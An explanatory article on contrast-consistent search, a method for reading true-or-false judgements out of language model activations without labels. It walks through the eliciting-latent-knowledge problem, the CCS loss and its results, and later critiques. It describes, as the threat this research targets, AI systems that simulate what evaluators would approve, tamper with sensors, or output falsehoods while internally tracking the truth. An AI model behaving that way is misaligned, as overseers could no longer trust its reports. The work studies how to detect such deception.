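# The rise and fall of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what language models know without labels

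## What eliciting latent knowledge means and why labels run out

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading answers to yes-or-no questions out of a language model's internal computations. It does not use the model's written answers or any examples marked as correct. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, saw it as a first practical step toward eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Within about a year, critics had given strong reasons to think that CCS often finds something other than knowledge.

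### Wrong answers from a model with the right information

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage directly rewards truth. The first rewards the model for repeating a common misconception where people would have written it, and the second rewards false answers when raters miss the error. Burns and colleagues argue that larger models alone will probably not fix this, because the problem is the training objective, not the model's abilities. They also point out that representing whether a statement is true is useful for many tasks, so the same training can lead a model to compute this internally, regardless of what it outputs.

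Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with about 600 million parameters, 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The conclusion followed in half of the questions. In the other half, a single change of meaning, usually from positive to negative, broke the inference. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%.

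The researchers then trained a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, and tested it on logical structures left out of its training. It scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. A baseline that used only word overlap between the texts reached 0.76, so surface cues account for some of the signal but far from all of it.

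The cause was a misplaced threshold. Before a model answers, it computes a score for each possible next word. The gap between the scores for YES and NO already ranked the conclusions well, at 0.89, but it never fell below zero. When Villuri and colleagues shifted the threshold by one fixed number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe beat the score gap by only 0.008. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be recoverable from a model's outputs with a better threshold, but ELK is about the cases where it isn't.

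### The 2021 report

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. Their running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators in which an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch the forecast videos and approve the action sequences whose video ends with the diamond in place.

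Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video correctly unless its computation contained the information that the swap or tampering would happen.

The report does not formally define "know". Informally, a system knows a fact, roughly, if some feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact and its predictions are good because of that feature. The report sets borderline cases aside and focuses on cases where the system gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

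The obvious remedy is to attach a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train it on simple scenarios where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and reports that location.
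- The human simulator takes the forecast video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and reports that.

The two give the same answer to every training question, so the training signal cannot distinguish them. They differ only when someone has fooled the camera, which is when the answer matters. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and scores better as a result. The two terms are still used. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which is about training models under several levels of oversight, starts from the same distinction.

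The report describes several possible fixes. A person could operate the vault, devise tricks that would deceive other people, and label the results using their knowledge of how the tricks worked. AI assistants could also help labellers understand more. Both measures would let people label a wider range of questions, but the reporter could still learn to simulate a better-informed human. Christiano and colleagues then consider penalising the reporter for being complicated or using too much computation, and find a counterexample to each penalty.

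One of these penalties comes close to the later idea behind CCS. Developers could compare the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise it for inconsistencies. The report's objection is that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent by giving whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. The authors reason that if consistency alone determined the truth, nobody would need a preference for simple theories to choose between rival consistent stories. They called this argument far from watertight and thought some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

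Later work put part of this on a formal footing. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it gives the value that the system itself finds most probable. They prove two results about training by feedback:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes of a learnable kind during training, every system that performs optimally on the training objective under all conditions simulates the evaluator.
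- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that depends only on behaviour may still produce a simulator.

Their example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" fit the data equally well, but they give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second theorem establishes a possibility without estimating its likelihood, and it covers only strategies based on behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2021, that if many reporters behave alike in training, choosing among them seems to require information beyond behaviour, such as the computation inside the model.

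### Worst case and average case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a worst-case solution, meaning a training strategy that works no matter what kind of computation training happens to produce. Its researchers played a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. One plausible failure was enough to reject the strategy. They required this because they feared that a method that worked for human-level systems could fail soon after systems passed that level, with little warning. ARC reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for outside ideas, that it could describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

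An average-case solution has to work on the models people actually train and the questions they ask, so a high error rate would rule it out but a contrived counterexample would not. Evidence for this approach comes from experiments on "quirky" models, cited in *Split Personality Training* (2026). Researchers had deliberately trained these models to err in certain contexts, and linear probes recovered the right answers from their internals although the outputs were wrong. CCS belongs to this average-case work because it was tested on existing models and ordinary question sets.

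The two standards also lead to different expectations about a model's internals. The 2021 report says that in a very simple case, a single unit of the network might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and people could read it directly. The report's concern is the opposite case, in which a familiar human concept corresponds to an enormously complicated function of the internals. Probing methods rely on something close to the simple case.

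### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, commonly hundreds or thousands, for each token. This list is called the activation. If we treat its numbers as coordinates, each statement the model reads becomes a point in a space, and a weighted sum of the coordinates measures how far the point lies along some direction.

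Suppose a model whose activations hold only two numbers, and suppose it reads four statements.

| Statement | Activation | First minus second | First plus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | (2, 1) | +1 | 3 |
| Cats are reptiles | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| Two plus two is four | (5, 4) | +1 | 9 |
| Two plus two is five | (4, 5) | −1 | 9 |

Neither number separates true from false by itself, but their difference does. It is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, which makes it a truth direction. A linear probe turns this into a probability:

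p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two activation numbers, w₁ and w₂ are weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With weights of 2 and −2 and a constant of 0, the probe assigns each true statement a probability of 0.88 and each false one 0.12.

In supervised training, someone labels each statement true or false, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. An unsupervised method receives only the four points. The truth direction separates the true statements from the false ones, but the sum of the two numbers separates animals from arithmetic, and those groups lie three times as far apart. The coordinates alone give no way to determine which split is truth and which is topic.

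*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study what each layer of a neural network contributes, and found that classes become easier to separate in deeper layers. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe on the first few layers did little better than guessing, and performance levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. According to *LPASS* (2025), researchers studying language models usually place a probe after each layer and train it on a dataset in which they already know the property of interest, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

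A supervised probe for truth therefore needs access to the model's activations and a set of correctly labelled statements. The labels must not coincide with some other property. If every true statement in the toy example were about cats and every false one about sums, a topic detector would fit the labels perfectly. The researcher also needs new labelled statements to test the probe. Passing that test shows only that the information can be read from the activations, and the model may not use it.

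### The trouble with labels

A supervised probe is a sensible choice for many questions. Villuri and colleagues, for example, had exact labels because they used logical arguments whose correct conclusions were known. But for questions that nobody can answer, a probe has the same problem as the reporter. If engineers label only the flaws they can find, a probe for "this code has a flaw" and a probe for "an engineer would see a flaw here" fit the training set equally well when the labels are correct, and the second fits better when the engineers make mistakes.

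Asking the model directly does not solve this problem. On its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI, a research group that later built on CCS, describes some form of asking as the most common approach but warns against relying on it for models that have learnt deceptive behaviour. It adds that the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that became prominent critics of CCS, at first especially liked that it needed no labels. They thought people easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows, and what it actually knows. Suppose a labeller believes that White is winning a chess position and guesses that the model has found a forced draw, while the model's computation in fact favours Black. A probe trained on her own view would learn human opinion, and one trained on her guess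 would learn her theory of the model. She needs labels that give the model's own assessments, but those are what the probe was meant to discover. Even perfectly accurate labels would not solve the problem if the model had mistaken beliefs, because they would record the facts rather than what the model believes.

Farquhar and colleagues later qualified this point, saying that supervision is probably feasible in many average-case situations and is a good place to start. The case for doing without labels is therefore strongest for questions that humans can't check. A method that never relied on human judgement has no obvious reason to fail on those questions. This is hard to test, however, because researchers can score a method only on questions whose answers they already have.

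Burns and colleagues studied a testable version of the problem. They took trained models and yes-or-no questions with definite answers, such as whether cats are mammals or whether 22 + 59 equals 237. They then tried to find the correct answers from the models' activations, without using labels or the models' own outputs. To do this, they relied on the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. They expected few other features inside a model to follow the same rule.

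## How contrast-consistent search works and what the 2022 paper measured

CCS turns the rule about opposite truth values into a training objective. Given a set of yes-or-no questions and a language model whose weights stay fixed, it trains a linear probe to give the two possible answers to each question probabilities that add up to one. Burns and colleagues tested it on six models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for their best method of asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels.

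### Contrast pairs and their activations

The researcher first writes down both answers to every question. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair made up of "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. Other pairs of answers work too. For a film review such as "I loved this movie", the question might be whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and the two texts end in "positive" and "negative". For news articles, where there were several topics to choose from, Burns and colleagues offered the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one as "choice 1" and "choice 2", in random order.

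The model then reads each text, and the researcher records the model's activation at the last token, by default in the last layer. In these experiments that token was usually part of the answer, so the model had processed the question and the proposed answer together by that point.

The two activations in a pair, a(x⁺) and a(x⁻), differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters, but the first may be much larger. CCS therefore treats the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts as separate groups and normalises each group by itself:

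ã(x⁺) = (a(x⁺) − μ⁺) / s⁺

ã(x⁻) = (a(x⁻) − μ⁻) / s⁻

Here μ⁺ and s⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations for all the "Yes" texts, and μ⁻ and s⁻ are the same for the "No" texts. The calculation runs separately for each coordinate.

Suppose again that an activation holds only two numbers. The first is 10 after "Yes" and −10 after "No". The second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

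| Text | True? | Activation | After subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | false | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | (−10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | true | (−10, 1) | (0, 1) |

The group means are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Subtracting them removes the effect of the answer word but keeps the effect of truth. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the training objective almost perfectly by using only the first number to give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. It would then answer "Yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues report that CCS does not work without the subtraction and that the division matters less.

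The subtraction works in this example because "Yes" is right for half of the questions. If "Yes" were always right, the second number would also be constant within each group, and the subtraction would erase it. The researchers prevented this by balancing the labels in each dataset. However, subtracting a mean removes only a constant shift. If the answer word changes the activation differently from one question to the next, some of its effect remains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the normalisation as only a partial remedy in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

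### From activations to answers

A linear probe turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(w · ã(x) + b)

Here w · ã(x) is short for the weighted sum of the coordinates. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. If the probe measures truth, the two should add up to one, and the consistency term penalises any departure from this:

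consistency term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability:

confidence term = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Burns and colleagues relate the confidence term to the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all n contrast pairs:

L = (1/n) Σ (consistency term + confidence term)

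Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower this loss. The researchers ran it ten times from different starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct. It needs the average because training only encourages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to agree:

P(Yes) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

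Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The two add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The answer is "Yes", with a probability of ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The table compares this with other possible outputs.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | P(Yes) |
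|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Swapping the two probabilities, from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.9), leaves the loss unchanged but changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". A probe that is right about every question and one that is wrong about every question can therefore have equally low loss. Because of this sign ambiguity, minimising the loss divides the statements into two groups without showing which group is true.

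When testing their probes, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading of the two groups, as true or false, was more accurate on the test labels, so no probe could score below 50%. They also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever group the probe puts that claim in is then the false group, provided that the model can evaluate such combinations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) instead added Platt scaling in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for such probes. Platt scaling passes the probe's score through a learnable scale and offset, which are ordinarily fitted using labelled examples.

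The original loss is also asymmetric. Reversing a probe by changing the sign of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The confidence term shrinks as the smaller probability approaches 0, but not as the larger one approaches 1. Farquhar and colleagues call this an unmotivated downward bias. It favours low probabilities for true and false statements alike, so it does not settle which group is true. Their corrected confidence term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both outputs a total loss of 0.02.

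### What the two terms do

A probe can minimise either term alone while ignoring the questions, by giving every text the same output. An output of 0.5 makes the consistency term zero, but the confidence term raises the loss to 0.25. An output of 0 makes the confidence term zero, but the consistency term raises the loss to 1. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, noted that a constant output of 0.4 gives the lowest loss, 0.20. A probe's loss is therefore evidence that it has found something only if it is below 0.20.

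The confidence term does more than block constant answers. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b, removing one term at a time, using five datasets on which full CCS scored between 87% and 100%. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but only between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. When they ruled out the constant solution by other means, such as fixing the length of w, the consistency term alone never averaged more than 77% on any dataset.

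Schouten and Bloem explain this result geometrically. A confident probability requires a large weighted sum, and for a fixed length of w, the sums are largest along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with hardly any variation, every weighted sum is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to about one whether or not the direction has anything to do with truth. The confidence term pushes CCS away from such directions and towards prominent features, which account for much of the variation in the activations. Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency is informative only relative to how much the activations vary along a direction.

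Low training loss may also fail to carry over to new questions. Burns and colleagues illustrate CCS with a histogram of its "Yes" probabilities on COPA, a cause-and-effect dataset. Roger learned from Burns that the histogram shows training data. In a rerun on test data, many probabilities were near 0.5 because the probe often rated both answers true or both false, and the test loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 that a constant guess would get.

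Accuracy still stayed high, which is possible because P(Yes) is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.90, the loss for that pair is above 1.5, but the answer is still "Yes". CCS can therefore often pick the right answer without producing anything like the coherent probabilities that motivated it.

### Models, datasets and baselines

The six models were of three kinds:

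- T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. Burns and colleagues tried CCS on both parts and kept the one that generally gave the lower loss. This was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.
- GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, is autoregressive, which means that it predicts each token from the tokens before it.
- RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, so they are hard to question directly. The researchers trained both further on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then used the gap between the scores for "follows" and "contradicts" as the model's answer.

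The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews (IMDB and Amazon), the topic of a text (AG News and DBpedia), inference between texts (RTE and QNLI), causes and story endings (COPA and Story-Cloze), questions about a passage (BoolQ), and physical common sense (PIQA). The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each, or 500 for COPA, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They worded each task in about nine ways and averaged the results over these prompts.

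The simplest comparison was zero-shot accuracy, how often the model answers correctly when asked directly. Many models lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers also calculated a calibrated version, moving the threshold until half of the predictions were "Yes". This suits these datasets especially well because half of the correct answers were "Yes". A similar correction greatly improved the small Qwen model's results in the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues. The supervised ceiling was the accuracy of logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe to labels, on the same activations.

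### Where the four-point advantage comes from

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CCS minus calibrated | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 | 84.6 |
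| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 | 90.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot on four of the five models included in the average and lost on RoBERTa. Without T5, its average advantage shrinks from 4.0 to about 1.9 points. The two largest gains were on T5 and GPT-J, whose direct answers were not much better than guessing. On average, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the supervised ceiling. On GPT-J, the only autoregressive model of the six, it remained more than 16 points below the ceiling.

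Burns and colleagues left T0 out because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, which inflates its direct answers. That justifies not comparing CCS with zero-shot on T0, but the T0 result is still evidence about how reliable CCS is. The supervised probe reached 90.7% on T0, so a linear probe could recover the answers from its activations, but CCS missed many of them. When the researchers trained a single CCS probe on all ten datasets, accuracy on T0 rose from 77.6% to 84.8%, while the mean for the other models hardly changed.

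They estimated the standard error of the average accuracies to be at most 0.8 points, based on 3,800 distinct test questions. By that estimate, a four-point difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. But the estimate does not account for the choice of models. The differences for individual models ranged from −2.2 to +12.7 points, so five models are too few to predict the result on a sixth with much confidence.

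CCS's accuracy varied less than calibrated zero-shot's when the wording of a task changed, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset and, in some cases, on the random starting weights. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 starting points. When they used activations at the answer token, accuracy averaged 93% on Amazon and 87% on IMDB and barely varied between runs. It averaged 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, close to guessing. On SNLI, another dataset about inference between sentences, single runs ranged from 49% to 90%. The original experiments kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which guards against some of this variation, but only if runs with lower loss are also more accurate.

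### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues mainly wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false, rather than to beat zero-shot accuracy, so they tried to make models answer wrongly. They placed absurd questions and answers before each prompt. In these, Americans live for 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so a model might answer incorrectly even if it internally represents the right answer.

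The prefix made little difference for most models. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell by 2.8 points for T5, 2.3 for T0 and 0.8 for DeBERTa, and rose slightly for RoBERTa and GPT-J. Only UnifiedQA's accuracy fell sharply, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same prompts rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

In the abstract of their ICLR paper, Burns and colleagues write that CCS stays accurate "even when models are prompted to generate incorrect answers". But they note in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a qualitatively similar effect to one with incorrect answers, so the false content may not have caused the drop in UnifiedQA's own accuracy. They suggest that the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the text UnifiedQA had learned from.

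The 2022 paper offers some evidence for the original reading. On the IMDB reviews, "positive" and "negative" were normally UnifiedQA's two most probable outputs. With the prefix, both became less probable, and many of the top candidates were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. This suggests that the model was imitating its context, but it may have been copying the type of answer more than the falsehood.

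The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder, and the result was weaker in the decoder, which is closer to the output. There, the prefix lowered CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for direct questioning. The test therefore shows that activations in one part of one model still separated right answers from wrong ones after an odd prompt had made its output less accurate. Whether CCS can detect when a model represents the truth but outputs something else remains untested by this experiment.

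### Other tests of what CCS finds

High accuracy on a dataset could come from something specific to that dataset, such as which of the two answer words is more often correct. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and applied the probe to all the others. For most datasets, the transferred probe was competitive with one trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly above the 71.2% that CCS reached without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that sentiment is an easy task, where right and wrong answers differ especially clearly inside the model.

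Transfer from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No" is good evidence against the idea that CCS only picks up particular words, but weaker evidence for a universal representation of truth. The researchers normalised each dataset's activations separately, so the probe still needed a batch of unlabelled questions from the new task. They also chose the probe's sign separately for each test set, so the results would not reveal whether it pointed towards truth in one task and towards falsehood in another.

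Roger later trained a single CCS probe on several datasets for UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The shared probe was about as accurate as probes trained on each dataset separately, which supports the transfer result for tasks that a model handles well.

In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on the middle layers than on the last layer. This suggests that CCS did not only recover what was already in the models' outputs, since the last layer directly precedes the output and should then have worked best. In GPT-J, the middle layers had only a slight advantage in the original tests, but Roger found a much larger one after adding a distracting suffix, so that the text no longer ended with the answer. This may be because the last layer of a model like GPT-J mainly carries information for predicting the next token, which after a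 suffix need not include whether the earlier answer was right.

Burns and colleagues also built a case in which the output should contain little useful information. They used DeBERTa without the extra training on MNLI, so the model had only learned to fill in missing words. They put the sentiment word near the start of the prompt, before the review, but still took the activation at the last token, far from that word. On Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93.7%, while a calibrated method that used the model's outputs at the same token scored 71.6%.

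The 22-point gap shows that the activation contained more information about the answer than the output at that position. The model might still have output this information if the prompt had a blank in place of the sentiment word. The test also used only one dataset, on which CCS does unusually well.

CCS did not need much data. The researchers trained it on 1, 2, 4 or more contrast pairs, repeating each test with 32 random samples and training only on the prompt with the best zero-shot accuracy. More pairs helped, but a few were often enough. A single pair sometimes gave good results, although these varied widely between datasets. The researchers took this success with so few pairs as a sign that the direction is easy to find. The means subtracted from each group of activations presumably came from a larger unlabelled set, since subtracting the mean of a single activation would leave only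 zeros.

### The clustering methods that came before CCS

Burns and colleagues also tested two simpler methods under the name contrastive representation clustering (CRC). Both start from the difference between the normalised activations in each pair:

c = ã(x⁺) − ã(x⁻)

The two texts contain the same question, so subtracting one's vector from the other's removes most of what they have in common. In the example with cats, the difference is (0, 2) when "Yes" is correct and (0, −2) when "No" is correct. It varies only in the second coordinate, which encodes truth.

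The first variant, CRC-TPC, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most, called the top principal component. It then sorts the questions into two groups by whether each question's difference is positive or negative along that direction.

The second variant, bimodal salience search (CRC-BSS), looks for a direction w along which the differences form two tight clusters. It minimises

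[var(w · c where w · c < 0) + var(w · c where w · c ≥ 0)] / var(w · c)

The numerator adds the variances within the two groups, and the denominator is the variance of all the differences together. Dividing by the total variance keeps the ratio the same however far the activations stretch along w, which removes a weakness of PCA. A network can stretch its activations along some direction and shrink them again in the next layer without changing its behaviour, so high variance does not necessarily mean that a feature matters to the model.

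Neither CRC-TPC nor CRC-BSS includes a term for consistent probabilities. They averaged 69.2% and 69.8% respectively, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Both scored higher than CCS on RoBERTa, but CRC-TPC reached only 58.9% on T0. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, took the small average gap as evidence that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance.

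CCS and CRC classify questions by the same rule, the sign of a weighted sum of c, and differ only in how they choose the weights. CCS answers "Yes" when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Both probabilities come from the same weights and constant, so this happens exactly when w · c is positive.

That choice can still matter. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the answer token in Llama-2-7b, CRC-TPC came close to the typical CCS result on most datasets. When they took them at the full stop after the answer, CRC-TPC dropped to 53% on Amazon, where CCS typically reached 93%. The useful direction was the second principal component instead of the first, and it scored 92%. On a dataset of numerical comparisons, the useful direction was the fourth component.

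Burns had met a similar problem while developing the method. By his account, he had a strong intuition that something like it should be possible, but his experiments showed no sign of success for some time because many details had to be right. A method based on PCA then worked occasionally, and further changes turned it into CRC-TPC. He noticed that a good direction often appeared among the top two components, not just as the first, and he doubted that variance was the right thing to look for. This led to CRC-BSS, which was more reliable.

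Burns then came to think of CRC as finding a direction with consistency properties. He also wanted an objective that relied less explicitly on the geometry of the activations, and further experiments led to CCS. The argument from logical consistency therefore developed as an interpretation of a clustering method that already worked. This history makes CRC's good performance less surprising, but it is not evidence against the argument.

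### Limits that the authors stated

CCS can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true from false statements, so that a supervised probe would also work. According to Burns and colleagues, this requires that the model be able to judge whether the text is true and that it actually do so while reading. They did not know when these two conditions hold. A model could have the relevant knowledge without applying it to a sentence, and its activations would then contain no answer for a probe to find.

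Burns and his colleagues also wrote that CCS needed to become more reliable, that its probabilities needed calibration, and that it handled only questions with two clear-cut answers. Its accuracy was still 12.5 points below the supervised ceiling. Burns separately acknowledged that CCS seemed to work less consistently on autoregressive models, for reasons the team did not understand well. Bashkansky and colleagues later improved the results on such models.

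The most important gap was that Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable experimental setting. They proposed lie detection as a good stress test once such a setting existed, and thought the method might need changes to ensure it recovered whether a text was true rather than what the model says about it.

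## The case for hope and who was persuaded

The 2022 paper tested CCS only on questions whose answers people could check. Shortly after it appeared, in December 2022, Burns explained why the method might also matter for questions that nobody can check, in a companion essay titled *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). The essay proposes that a refined version of CCS could become a key component of a plan for aligning systems that know more than any human. The argument has four steps:

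- A method that never uses human judgement has no particular reason to stop working where human judgement runs out.
- A superhuman language model will represent whether a statement is true, in a form simple enough for a probe to read.
- Few other features inside the model will obey the same logical rules as truth.
- Researchers can pick out the model's own belief from those few features without knowing any of the answers.

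### From existing models to superhuman ones

Burns imagines GPT-n, a far more capable successor to GPT-3 that developers train to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became very good at predicting articles that nobody has written yet, it would contain an excellent model of the world, but nobody would know how to recover its beliefs, even in principle. Human feedback would not solve this. Much of the system's knowledge would go unused if it made only claims that people can assess, but training would reward the raters' mistakes if it made other claims too.

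Nobody can experiment on GPT-n yet, so researchers need some reason to think that results on existing models will carry over. For Burns, the biggest difference between GPT-3 and GPT-n is that human feedback more or less suffices to align GPT-3 but probably would not suffice for GPT-n. Experiments that rely on human labels therefore depend on something that will later be missing. CCS uses no labels, so it treats a question about cats the same way as a question beyond every human expert, and success on the first is some evidence about the second. In an interview published on 17 January 2023, Burns described this as a general way of doing alignment research, in which researchers make today's problem as similar as possible to the future one, for example by avoiding human feedback.

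Burns uses "unsupervised" in a strict sense that excludes a language model's raw outputs, even though nobody labels the text the model first learns from. Those outputs are essentially predictions of what people would write, so they are unreliable in the same way people are. CCS therefore ignores them.

One reader of the essay suggested that "contrastive" would be a more precise word. CCS needs pairs of texts that differ in truth, and finding them is generally as hard as labelling, except for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must be right. The reader doubted that a set of such questions could produce good answers to open-ended ones, and thought supervision was the more general tool.

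The first step of the argument removes one reason to expect failure but leaves others, including an important one that Burns named. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", whereas a superhuman model might also represent what the model itself takes to be true. If he was right, the accuracy of CCS on existing models shows that it can find the first kind of feature, but not which kind it would find in a model that had both. The two would agree on most questions that people can answer, so an ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish them.

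### Why truth should be there to find

Burns gives three general reasons to expect a readable representation of truth. The first is that representing truth should help a model predict text. Training tends to produce features that improve a model's predictions, which is why image models learn to detect edges and language models learn to track sentiment. A text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so a model that represents whether the earlier statements were true can better predict the later ones.

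The second reason is that useful features often take a simple form. In some early language systems, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Linear probes can also sort photographs into categories with high accuracy using the activations of image models trained without the category names. If truth is represented in a similar way, it may correspond to a direction in activation space. The third reason is that truth is logically consistent, a property CCS uses directly.

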